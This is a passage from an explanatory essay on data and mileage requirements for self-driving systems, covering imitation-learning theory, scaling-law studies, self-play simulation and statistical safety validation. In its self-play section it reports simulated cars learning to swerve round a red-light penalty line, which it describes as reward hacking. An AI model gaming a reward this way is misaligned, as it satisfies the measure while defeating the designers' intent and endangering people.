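The analysis by Foster and colleagues requires the copy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. That is possible when the choice is left, right or straight on, but a steering angle can take any value, so the copy is always slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the resulting error can grow exponentially with T, far faster than T², even in a system that naturally damps out disturbances. In their construction, the demonstrations fit two different machines, and the corrections that steady one destabilise the other. Rounding the angles to a fixed set of values does not fully solve the problem, because *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that rounding adds its own error, which also grows with T and which more demonstrations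 cannot remove.

These are worst cases, and the walking robot copied by Foster and colleagues also had continuous actions but showed no such explosion. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that copying works if the demonstrations are varied enough, and their simulations suggest that having the copy commit to several actions at a time helps. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports both remedies. For a company recording human drivers, the practical advice is to look for untidy driving as well as good driving.

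In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert who occasionally makes mistakes and a learner that aims to match the expert without those mistakes. If 1% of the expert's actions are mistakes, lengthening the task from 1,000 steps to 2,000 multiplies the number of recordings needed by about 23,000. If the learner can instead ask the same expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the number of sessions that guarantees success quadruples. Their experiments used arithmetic problems and language models, so the results don't provide a figure for driving, but they are a good reason to expect corrections to matter when the teachers are people.

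The theory no longer supports the claim that copying always fails on long tasks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, focuses on what is probably the right question, whether the demonstrations cover the situations the system will meet when it acts on its own.

### Learners that ask for help

An expert cannot label every moment of every drive, so it would help if the learner could choose which moments to ask about. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines a learner that may answer "I don't know" and then receive the correct answer. Any other answer it gives must, with high probability, be correct within a set tolerance. The number of times it may say "I don't know" has a fixed limit, whatever situations arise and in whatever order. The guarantee therefore holds in driving, where the learner's own actions affect which situations come next.

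The simplest such learner keeps a list of every rule that fits what it has seen. If all the rules imply the same answer, it gives that answer, and if they differ, it asks. Each question eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with M rules asks at most M − 1 questions. The paper's example is a bar where one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner asks at most 379 times, even though more than a million different crowds are possible. But with a million candidate rules, a learner that never guesses could need 999,999 questions, while about 1,700 examples are enough for a learner allowed to be wrong 1% of the time.

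In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, Chernova and Veloso (2014) built a practical version for a simulated motorway. The learner drives a car at 60 mph among slower traffic and can only stay in its lane or move one lane left or right. It requests help from its teacher when the situation is unlike any it has been shown, or when its confidence in its chosen action falls below a threshold. As it learns, it requests help less often, and training ends when it can drive repeatedly without requesting any. This stopping rule is appealing because, unlike a fixed 50 hours, it adapts to the learner.

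The researchers compared this method of choosing what to teach with others. Every method started with the same 300 demonstrations, each a single labelled decision.

| Who chose the training examples | Demonstrations by the end of training | Time spent touching another car |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, by judgement | 1,300 | 2.7% |
| Car, with one fixed confidence threshold | 1,008 | 3.8% |
| Car, with adjustable thresholds | 504 | 1.9% |
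| Teacher, by correcting mistakes | 547 | 0% |
| Car with adjustable thresholds, plus teacher's corrections | 703 | 0% |

The car with adjustable thresholds had finished learning by its own measure after 504 demonstrations, but it still hit other cars, typically by merging too close and touching a bumper. Chernova and Veloso attribute such mistakes mainly to over-generalisation, in which the car confidently treated a new situation like ones it had been taught. Because it was confident, it stopped asking for demonstrations before the fault was corrected. A more overconfident car would have stopped even sooner and appeared to need fewer demonstrations.

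The theory has the same gap, because Li and colleagues assume that the true rule is on the learner's list. If it isn't, the remaining rules can all agree on a wrong answer. Human novices have a similar problem, since a teenager who doesn't notice a hazard developing won't ask about it.

The bumper-touching ended once the teacher watched the car act and corrected it afterward, whether or not it had asked for help, and collisions in the test fell to zero. A better stopping rule would therefore count the supervisor's corrections along with the learner's requests. Even that rule should be used with care, because the final test lasted 1,000 steps, a little over three minutes of driving, and a car with a high crash rate could finish a run that short without a collision. The simulator also paused whenever the car asked for help, which real traffic wouldn't do, and the researchers slowed it down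 so that the teacher could correct accurately.

### Why the theory gives no number of hours

The basic bound can require far more driving data than a real system uses. A modest neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 32 bits, can represent 2 to the power of 32 million different rules. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22 million, so for an error rate of 1% the bound requires about 2.2 billion examples. At ten camera frames a second, that is over 60,000 hours of driving, even if every frame counted as a fresh example, which it doesn't, because neighbouring frames are nearly the same. Yet Goecks and colleagues cite a system that learned to steer from camera images using around 100 hours of human driving.

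The bound is correct but loose, because it guarantees success for any task the network could represent, including absurd ones, and real roads are much more regular. DAgger's guarantee is similarly loose. It requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to T. For a lap of about 1,000 decisions, that suggests hundreds or thousands of rounds, but the kart needed 15.

A tighter bound would not be enough to work out how many demonstrations a real car needs either, because nobody knows the other quantities. The harm from a mistake, u, ranges from almost nothing to a death, depending on what is in the next lane. The rate at which a car disagrees with an expert driver is also different from its crash rate, since most disagreements are harmless and a few are fatal. We can use the theory to identify which kinds of experience are worth collecting and how the amount needed grows with the length of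 the task. Finding the actual amount requires training real systems on more and more data and measuring how they improve.

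## Experiments on how driving systems improve with more data

In *Learning From Observation*, a short essay written just before 2020, Yann LeCun asked why many people learn to drive fairly safely in 20 hours of practice when imitation learning takes hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards and penalties) takes millions. LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, concluded that machines were missing something big. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) repeats the comparison, and LeCun (2024) put it on a lecture slide as a claim about any 17-year-old.

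Twenty hours of practice is a reasonable figure for basic competence in a human driver, since the Virginia teenagers who practised least averaged 17 hours and still got their licences. The figures for machines are harder to judge because the hours a system needs depend on how much of the driving it has to do and how well.

### Steering after 72 hours, and after 20 minutes

Some early systems learned from very little data. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) at NVIDIA collected about 72 hours of human driving and trained a small neural network to turn the view from one front camera into a steering angle. To give the network examples of recovering from drift, they also recorded from a camera on each side of the windscreen. The side cameras showed the road roughly as it would look if the car had drifted, and the team paired those images with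 the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds.

The team scored the network by how much of the time it could steer without help, assuming that each human intervention took six seconds:

autonomy = (1 − (interventions × 6) / elapsed seconds) × 100

If each intervention counts as six seconds of human driving, ten interventions in ten minutes mean the car steered itself 90% of the time. On a typical drive in New Jersey the figure was about 98%, which still means 12 interventions an hour. The car also covered ten miles of a divided highway with no interventions. The score left out lane changes and turns from one road to another. The engineers had removed both from the training data, so the 72 hours of data taught the car little beyond lane-following.

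In 2018, Wayve, a British start-up, got a car to follow a lane after 20 minutes of training. According to New Atlas' *After just 20 hours of training*, the system started with no information about what the pedals or steering wheel did. A human took the wheel whenever the car made a mistake, and the software treated each takeover as a penalty and each stretch without one as a reward. By 2019, after 20 hours of training, the car could drive a few blocks of Cambridge that were new to it, giving way at junctions and obeying traffic lights.

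That matches LeCun's figure for a person, but the car steered jerkily and stayed below 11 miles an hour in the company's video. These results show that a machine can learn the most common part of driving in no more hours than a teenager practices, while the hundreds of thousands of hours go into learning the rest.

### What ten times the data buys

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested how much each extra hour of recordings helps. They trained a newer NVIDIA network on ten sets of recordings, doubling in size from 16 hours to 8,192. The network received an image from the front camera, the car's current motion and an instruction such as an upcoming left turn, and predicted the car's path over the next three seconds. The main measure was the distance between the car's predicted position at the end of those three seconds and where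 the human driver had taken it.

The error fell along a power law, a curve on which multiplying the data by some factor always multiplies the error by some other, fixed factor. In this case the power law sat on top of a floor that more data did not lower. Converted into metres, the fitted curve is roughly

error = 0.85 + 2.13 × hours^(−0.396)

Each tenfold increase in data multiplies the second term by 10^(−0.396), or about 0.4, which removes 60% of the remaining error above the floor. Later increases therefore reduce the error much less than the first.

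| Hours of driving | Average error after three seconds | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.56 m | |
| 160 | 1.14 m | 27% |
| 1,600 | 0.97 m | 15% |
| 16,000 | 0.90 m | 7% |
| 160,000 | 0.87 m | 3% |

The last two rows extend the curve beyond the data. Naumann and colleagues made the same kind of projection from 8,192 hours, estimating that a 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% about 29,000 and 5% about 273,000. On this curve, no amount of driving would bring a 7% improvement. Even these projections may be too optimistic, because curves the team fitted to only the smaller datasets predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error that actually took 8,192.

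The floor depends partly on the network, though. When the team roughly doubled the size of the part that processes images, the larger network matched the smaller one's best result with about 3,000 hours, so the number of hours needed also varies by system.

Improvement also varied with the type of driving. Lane-keeping, which made up 92% of the recordings, improved fastest. Lane changes improved more slowly, and improvement on turns began to level off at the largest dataset, where the error was still about twice that for lane-keeping.

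Waymo researchers Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used over fifty times as much data in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. Their dataset covered 447,000 hours, or 5.6 million miles, of driving by safety drivers with the automation off. The models used a structured description of the scene, with the positions of road users, lanes and traffic lights, to predict how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds. The team trained 84 models, increasing model size and data together as the computing budget rose more than a hundredfold. For every tenfold increase in computing, the best results came from making the model about four times as large and training it on a little under three times as many examples.

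Waymo's prediction error also followed a power law plus a constant. Some of that constant could be real unpredictability, since nobody can know which way a pedestrian will step. Baniodeh and colleagues think it more likely comes from the limits of their dataset, the simplified description of each scene, and the overlap between training examples. If so, better data could lower it.

They also found that the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computing, and needed correspondingly more data. One likely reason is that most driving is uneventful, so the training data must cover many hours to include unusual events.

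The results from 2026 are mixed. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of how well models detect objects around the car, found that more data always helped but that the curves flattened. It attributes the flattening to imperfect automatic labels and repetitive driving data. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) found no such limit in more than 200 training runs of models that generate driving video. Repeating the same 5,500 hours helped about as much as adding new recordings. The researchers attribute this to their training method, which adds fresh random noise on every pass, so the model can still learn from a clip it has already seen. Their fitted curve predicted to within 3.6% the error of a model eight times larger than any used in the fit. But generating convincing video of traffic is a different task from driving, and a model could do it well without being able to judge when to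 brake.

### Why a better average can hide rare failures

All the curves so far come from open-loop tests, in which the system makes predictions while a human's recorded driving decides what happens next. In a closed-loop test the system drives, so its mistakes affect the situations it meets. Learning theory gives good reason to expect worse results in closed-loop tests, and Naumann and colleagues at NVIDIA found them when their networks drove a simulated car on two quiet stretches of highway, where the main task was to stay in lane. The distance between departures from the road grew with the data up to 256 hours, then levelled off at about one kilometre. Between 256 and 8,192 hours, the fitted curve shows the average prediction error falling by about a sixth, but driving on the simulated highway did not improve.

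Baniodeh and colleagues tested Waymo's models in 30-second closed-loop simulations and counted a failure whenever a model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as the computing budget grew.

The two tests differ enough that both results may be right. NVIDIA's networks were trained on real camera images but tested on computer-generated ones, although altering the training images to reduce the mismatch did not help. Waymo's models received the same kind of scene description in testing as in training. Waymo's software also generated 128 possible plans at every step and favoured one close to the rest, which would tend to discard outliers. Waymo's result is more encouraging for the idea that data improves driving, but its count combines dawdling with crashing, and the researchers say their range of computing budgets is too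 narrow to establish a law.

Even a closed-loop average can improve while the dangerous cases get worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that one moment in 100,000 is dangerous and that the system's prediction is off by five metres in those moments, which adds only 0.00005 metres to the average error. If the error in those moments doubled, the average would rise by another 0.00005 metres. A 1% reduction in error during ordinary driving would lower it by about 0.009 metres, 180 times as much, so the average would improve overall even though the car had become more dangerous.

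Recordings also contain few such moments to learn from. New Atlas points out that developers are holding back their cars because of the kind of event that happens once in 100,000 miles. If the recordings were a random sample of driving, NVIDIA's 250,000 miles would contain two or three examples of any one such event, and Waymo's 5.6 million miles would contain 56. Concern about rare events is also behind Elon Musk's much larger figure for Tesla, 10 billion miles.

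Developers can get more from additional data by targeting rare cases. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024), which draws on about 30,000 hours of driving in varied cities, stresses the value of this approach. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises the earlier paper's finding that adding rare scenarios helped more than adding scenarios at random. An hour at a difficult junction can be worth many hours on an empty highway, which is another reason that hours of driving are a poor measure of how much a system has learned.

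### Practice without a human driver

A simulator can produce rare events in any quantity. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, an Apple system that learned to drive without seeing any human driving. It learned through self-play, which means practising against copies of itself. One neural network controlled every moving car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in the simulated towns and learned from all of their experiences at once. It gained reward for reaching destinations and lost reward for collisions, running red lights and harsh manoeuvres. The designers varied the size of these rewards and penalties between road users, so some drove cautiously and others ran red lights. No road user could see another's settings or destination, so each had to cope with others that might drive recklessly.

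The network drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days, on one machine with eight graphics processors. That is about 9,500 years of driving, or 83 million hours, so LeCun's "millions" is an underestimate. At the team's figure of less than $5 per million kilometres, the driving would have cost under $8,000. Because the network soon learned little from ordinary driving, the training process discarded up to 80% of the experience and focused on moments when the choice of action mattered.

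The cars learned some skills much later than others. In a test with all lanes but one blocked, cars in the farthest lane could sometimes merge after about 3 million kilometres of training, and every car merged reliably after 90 million. The cars needed the full 1.6 billion kilometres to learn to handle a junction where three streams of traffic had to merge without lights.

With no further training, GIGAFLOW beat the best previous specialist system on each of three standard driving tests. In one test, built from recordings of real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. The team reviewed all 187 and judged that GIGAFLOW could have avoided five. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into it or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

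GIGAFLOW averaged 17.5 years of driving, or more than 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Every vehicle in that test ran the same network, with its settings turned towards safety and with fewer random disturbances than in training. The result therefore shows that careful copies of one driver rarely hit each other, but not that GIGAFLOW drives more safely than Americans, who average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

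GIGAFLOW also had an easier view of the road than a real car, which has to work out the positions and speeds of nearby road users from its sensors. GIGAFLOW received these directly, though with some noise and with some road users hidden. *Pictura* (2026) notes that few, if any, on-board sensors could supply such information. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) argues that closing this gap does not require a photorealistic simulator, and trains its cars on simple drawn images of boxes and lanes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues themselves say that nobody can make claims about the physical world until someone transfers such a system to it.

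A team in Estonia is trying to do that. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar networks on a detailed map of the city of Tartu, where they hope to run a real car. On one standard set of test routes, their networks scored about 30 out of 100, compared with GIGAFLOW's 93. The gap is unsurprising, since their networks were a tenth of the size and had far less practice, and it is less informative than the particular mistakes the networks made.

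The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised cars for crossing it. Some cars learned to swerve into the oncoming lane and drive round the end of the line. This is reward hacking, earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend.

The team also staged 63 meetings between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that should have given way. No cars collided, but in 59% of the meetings the car on the main road gave way. When the researchers hid the yield lines, behaviour changed in only one case. The copies had learned to avoid each other in a way that had nothing to do with the rules, whereas a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

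*SPACeR* (2025) names this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Right of way is a convention, and copies of one driver that practise only with each other need not settle on the human version. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding explicit rewards or some imitation of people. Self-play can provide nearly unlimited practice in avoiding collisions, but the conventions still have to come from some human driving or a careful statement of the rules.

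### What a teenager has already learned

LeCun's figure of 20 hours excludes everything a learner knew before starting to drive. A post on the forum LessWrong about how efficiently machines learn argues that people who learn to drive in thirty hours are adapting to the task after nearly two decades of what engineers would call pretraining. A sixteen-year-old can already judge distances and tell a parked car from a moving one. LeCun's essay posing the puzzle similarly suggests that people learn quickly because they have built a model of the world by watching it.

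At 15 waking hours a day, a 16-year-old learner has been awake for about 88,000 hours. Waymo's 447,000 hours are more than 20,000 times the learner's 20 hours of practice, but only about five times her waking life. Nobody has shown that Waymo's models needed all of their hours or that a teenager needs all of hers.

The LessWrong post also cites an experiment on how much prior knowledge matters. Researchers removed cues that people rely on in a simple platform game, for example by disguising ladders and monsters. When the main cues were all removed together, people took over 20 minutes to finish, up from under 2. However, the quantity of sensory experience cannot be the whole explanation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, points out in the discussion that people born blind receive only a tiny fraction of the usual sensory data, yet are about as capable as anyone else except where sight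 is directly relevant.

The post had cited Byrnes as someone who took the gap as a sign that much better learning algorithms had yet to be found. Byrnes replied that he had made a different argument. He agrees that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours with Waymo's data, but argues that the machine would still do worse in a fair comparison. In his example, engineers give a general learning algorithm the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, followed by 30 hours in a real car with little instruction. He argues that no known algorithm would then drive like a person, because if one could, somebody would have done this by now instead of taking the far harder route that Waymo and Tesla took.

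The post's author concedes that some ideas are still missing but doubts that the route would be so easy. A model large enough to learn that way might not fit in a car's computer. The author sees about a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which would still be hundreds of times as much practice as a learner gets.

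Waymo's experiments offer some evidence that a machine, like a human passenger, can learn a good deal about driving by watching others during pretraining. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the movements of other road users, leaving out the Waymo car itself. These models could still predict the Waymo car's path reasonably well, and ten miles of watching others was as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. However, all of these observations came from Waymo's own cars.

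Teaching the pretrained models to follow a given route then took less than a thousandth of the computing used for pretraining. But the models were pretrained only on traffic, whereas a teenager has spent most of those 88,000 hours indoors, at school or on foot. When earlier experience is counted for both, the remaining human advantage is the ability to apply what was learned elsewhere to driving.

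Byrnes's contest is therefore the fair comparison of learning ability, since it gives the person and the machine similar backgrounds and the same practice. It is a poor guide to how much data a company should collect, because a company can pool experience from thousands of cars and simulate the rest, so its system doesn't need to learn as efficiently as a teenager. A comparison meant to guide data collection also has to hold the person and the machine to the same standard. LeCun's 20 hours produce a beginner who is entering the most dangerous months of driving, while the hundreds of thousands of hours go towards a system that has to be good enough to carry passengers around a city with nobody at the wheel.

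## How many miles it takes to prove a driver safe

A thousand miles without a crash would not be enough to tell the girl who grew up driving on a ranch from her unready classmate. A self-driving car can cover far more miles before anyone decides whether to release it. But its makers usually want to show that it crashes less often than ordinary drivers, and the rarer crashes are, the more miles it takes to measure their rate.

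### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car has the same small chance F of causing a death in every mile it drives. The chance that it gets through n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very nearly exp(−Fn). A tester who wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below F must drive far enough that a car with rate F would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting exp(−Fn) equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence, gives the zero-failure bound:

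n = −ln(1 − C) / F

At 95% confidence, −ln(1 − C) is almost exactly 3, so the car must drive three times the average distance between failures without failing.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this formula to self-driving cars. American driving caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years, travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven 1.3 million miles. A large commercial driverless service can cover such distances only after its release, which the test was meant to justify.

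The formula also shows that a short test proves little. California requires 50,000 supervised miles. If a company's cars drive that far without a crash, the company can be 95% confident only that they crash less than once every 17,000 miles. American drivers have a reported crash about once every 530,000 miles.

"95% confidence" means that a car less safe than the benchmark would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that there is a 95% chance the car is safe. Many safe cars would also fail. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 95% chance of at least one death within 275 million miles, and a car twice as safe would have a 78% chance. To have an 80% chance of passing, a car would need to be about 13 times as safe as human drivers.

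### Why a 20% improvement takes 11 billion miles

A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real improvement. Power matters more when the car is only somewhat better than human drivers. Suppose its true death rate is 20% below theirs. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would average 3 deaths and the car 2.4, a difference too small to detect.

Counts of rare events typically vary by about the square root of the expected number. The gap in expected deaths between the car and human drivers grows in proportion to the miles driven, while the chance variation grows only with their square root, so the gap eventually stands out. After 5 billion miles, the expected counts are 54 deaths for human drivers and 43 for the car, with a typical variation of 6.6. To claim an improvement with 95% confidence, the tester needs the car's count to be at least 11 (1.645 times 6.6) below 54, or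 about 43 at most. The car's count will fall below that half the time, so the test has 50% power.

Raising the power to 80% takes more than 11 billion miles, by which point the expected counts are 124 and 99. If h is the human rate and r the car's, the formula is

n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Because the gap between the rates is squared, small improvements take a very large number of miles to demonstrate. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

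Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need far fewer miles.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without one, for 95% confidence | Miles to show a 20% improvement, with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The 100-car fleet would need about 500 years to drive the miles in the last column for deaths, seven years for injuries and three for crashes. A well-funded company could therefore compare its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers before release, but not their death rate.

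Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human benchmark as known exactly. Many minor crashes never reach the police, and Kalra and Paddock give estimates of 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles for the true human rates. A company that logs every scrape and compares the total with police reports will make its car look worse than it is. The human benchmark also changes over time (American drivers had 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), so a car that beat the average driver at the start of a 12-year test might not do so by the end.

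### What the calculation takes for granted

The calculation assumes a constant failure rate. A car is more likely to crash on some miles than on others, but this matters little if the test contains the same mix of miles as later service. Change over time is harder to deal with. The overall record overstates the present risk if the car is getting better and understates it if the car is getting worse. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) cite an earlier finding that the accident rate of self-driving cars looked constant, but they don't think this is enough to justify the assumption.

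The roads must also be representative. RAND's benchmark covers every kind of American road, so a clean record in sunny suburbs can't be compared with it. Even when a company moves the same car to easier conditions, it can't keep all its earlier evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a car tested in winter that will now drive in summer. If the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, the paper's cautious method lets 1,000 winter traffic scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 in summer.

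The formula treats each mile as an independent trial, but outcomes on real miles are linked. A car that handles a junction well on Monday will probably handle it well on Tuesday, so a thousand trips along one route are much less informative than a thousand different trips. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, after long testing, assuming independence can give the most optimistic answer consistent with what the assessor believes. If the assessor allows for linked outcomes, more failure-free testing can eventually reduce confidence, because a very long run without failures may suggest that successes come in streaks, in which case the run is weak evidence of how often the car fails.

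Finally, the software must stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Under this rule, every update resets the mile count to zero. If RAND's 100 cars got new software every month, they would drive about 1.8 million miles on each version. That is just enough to bound the crash rate, but less than half the miles needed to bound the injury rate and under 1% of those needed to bound the death rate.

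### Using what was known before the test

Ignoring all earlier evidence about a car when starting a road test seems wasteful. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor begin with a probability that the car is safe, called a prior, and revise it as the miles come in. But a full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor makes only a few defensible statements, and the calculation uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least reassuring result.

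Suppose that simulation and design checks have made an assessor 90% sure that a car is 100 times as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable case, the remaining 10% is the chance that the car is only slightly worse than human drivers, because such a car is the hardest to detect. The odds that the car is safe start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. The clean record therefore has to be about 2.1 times as likely for the safe car as for the slightly worse one, which takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If the assessor was only 10% sure at first, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the requirement rises to 476 million miles.

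So the reduction in miles comes almost entirely from the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how many similar systems, checked in a similar way, later proved free of safety faults. There is little such evidence for cars controlled by machine learning. Even the choice between supposedly neutral priors changes the required mileage. A flat prior gives RAND's 275 million miles, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives about 176 million with no additional evidence about the car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) recommends the flat prior until there is an accepted method for turning expert knowledge into a better one.

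The conservative method also requires many more miles once people have died. After 43 deaths, an assessor who began 90% sure would need 79 billion miles to support a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 5 billion in RAND's calculation.

Zhao and colleagues use the same approach to work out how much earlier driving is worth after an update. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. The requirement for the new version depends on how sure the assessor is that it is no worse:

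- if certain, no further miles;
- if 99% sure, about 19 million more without a death;
- if 80% sure, about 170 million more.

The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles that the old version needed. This is because the assessor had strong independent grounds for trusting the old version, but trusts the new one only by comparison with it. If there is a 20% chance that the comparison is wrong, no number of miles driven by the old version can remove that doubt.

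It is hard to see how a company could honestly claim to be 99% sure. The natural evidence would be its record of past updates. By the zero-failure bound, the company would need about 300 updates in a row that had not made the car more dangerous to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 100 do, and someone would have to check that each one had not.

### Starting small and adding cars

An assessor can also ask for less than a guarantee about the death rate. Before expanding a fleet, a company mainly needs to know whether it is likely to have an accident in the coming months. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to new aircraft. Flight tests can't support a safety claim about an aircraft type's whole life, but they might support one about the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If those months pass safely, they become evidence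 for the next six, when more aircraft will be flying.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) quantify this process in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*. Their assessor starts with some confidence that the system has no safety faults. A bad fault would probably have shown up already, and a very slight one is unlikely to show up soon, so the calculation assumes the most troublesome fault between the two. If the assessor starts out 92% sure that there are no faults, a period without accidents supports 95% confidence that there will be none during the next stretch of driving, even if it is five times as long.

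A growing fleet takes less than five times as long to do five times as much driving. When cars join at a steady rate, one accident-free year supports 95% confidence for about another year and five months. A sudden expansion shortens the period further. In one example, a company quadruples its production rate after five years, and the period it can be confident about falls from 7.2 years to 4.5. A company can therefore use the method to decide how quickly to add cars.

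The weakness is again the starting confidence, since 92% is already close to 95%. Starting that high may be reasonable for a driverless train or a truck in a fenced-off mine, where the task is simple enough that engineers could hope to remove every dangerous fault. Nobody has comparable grounds for believing that a car on public roads is free of dangerous faults. For such cars, Bishop and colleagues start from a weaker belief, 80% confidence that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and find that their approximation holds for only about the first million kilometres. Other road users also bear the risk during this early period, when the evidence is weakest.

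### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An ordinary test has a fixed length. If a death occurs before 275 million miles, the car has failed, and the tester can't keep driving to see whether the record improves. If the tester did continue to 435 million miles, the right length for a test that allowed one death from the start, a car as dangerous as the benchmark would have two chances to pass, and its probability of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the company must therefore begin a new test, after modifying the car if the failure was serious enough.

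Sequential tests avoid this by setting a stopping rule in advance. The best-known one, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two possible failure rates and tracks how much better one explains the record than the other. In a test of the human death rate against half that rate, with 95% confidence and 80% power, the tester can stop and accept the car after about 509 million miles without a death. Each death adds 127 million miles to the required distance, and the tester rejects the car if deaths come too quickly.

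This is more than RAND's 275 million, so a sequential test doesn't save miles for a car with a perfect record. It saves miles when some failures occur, because the miles already driven still count. Some proposed sequential tests appear to need fewer miles. Betschinske and colleagues found that one of them saved miles by comparing a barely acceptable car with a worse one, which removes the guarantee that unacceptable cars will rarely pass.

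### Counting milder events, or testing the parts

Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. If the ratio were the same for a self-driving car, researchers could estimate its death rate from its crashes after far less driving, and from its near-crashes sooner still. But the ratio comes from the way people drive. A machine could be excellent at avoiding bumps in car parks and still, very rarely, fail to see a lorry across the road, which would give it a low crash rate but a high death rate.

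Engineers can make the link stronger by choosing an event that has to happen before the dangerous one. An emergency braking system brakes needlessly only if it first predicts a collision that isn't coming. The rate of needless braking is the rate of false predictions multiplied by the chance that a false prediction triggers the brakes. False predictions are more frequent than needless braking, so their rate takes less driving to measure. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the chance that a false prediction triggers the brakes is hard to estimate, because estimating it from the same test drives takes extra miles and an estimate from an older system may not apply to the new one.

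The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. In the paper's example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions and fails four times, twice in each way. A log that records only the total number of failures doesn't show how many were the dangerous kind. Salako and Muhammad find that even assessors who try to allow cautiously for this missing detail can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

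BMW reduced the mileage needed to prove its first Level 3 system safe, partly by measuring components separately. The system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and calls the attempt to prove safety by mileage alone the "approval trap". It illustrates the method with a car that has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, one sensor misses none, another misses one and the third misses two.

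After allowing for the small sample, the three sensors' estimated chances of missing a pedestrian are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. The car fails to brake only if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian. If they fail independently, the chance of that is about 1 in 91,000. Testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, about 100 times as much data as measuring the sensors separately.

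The figures are invented to explain the method, and the saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, a combination of rain, darkness and a partly hidden pedestrian makes all three sensors fail at once. The car's real failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, but there would be a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 encounters included such a case. BMW's full method therefore includes a separate analysis of how failures might be linked.

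### Making danger common in simulation

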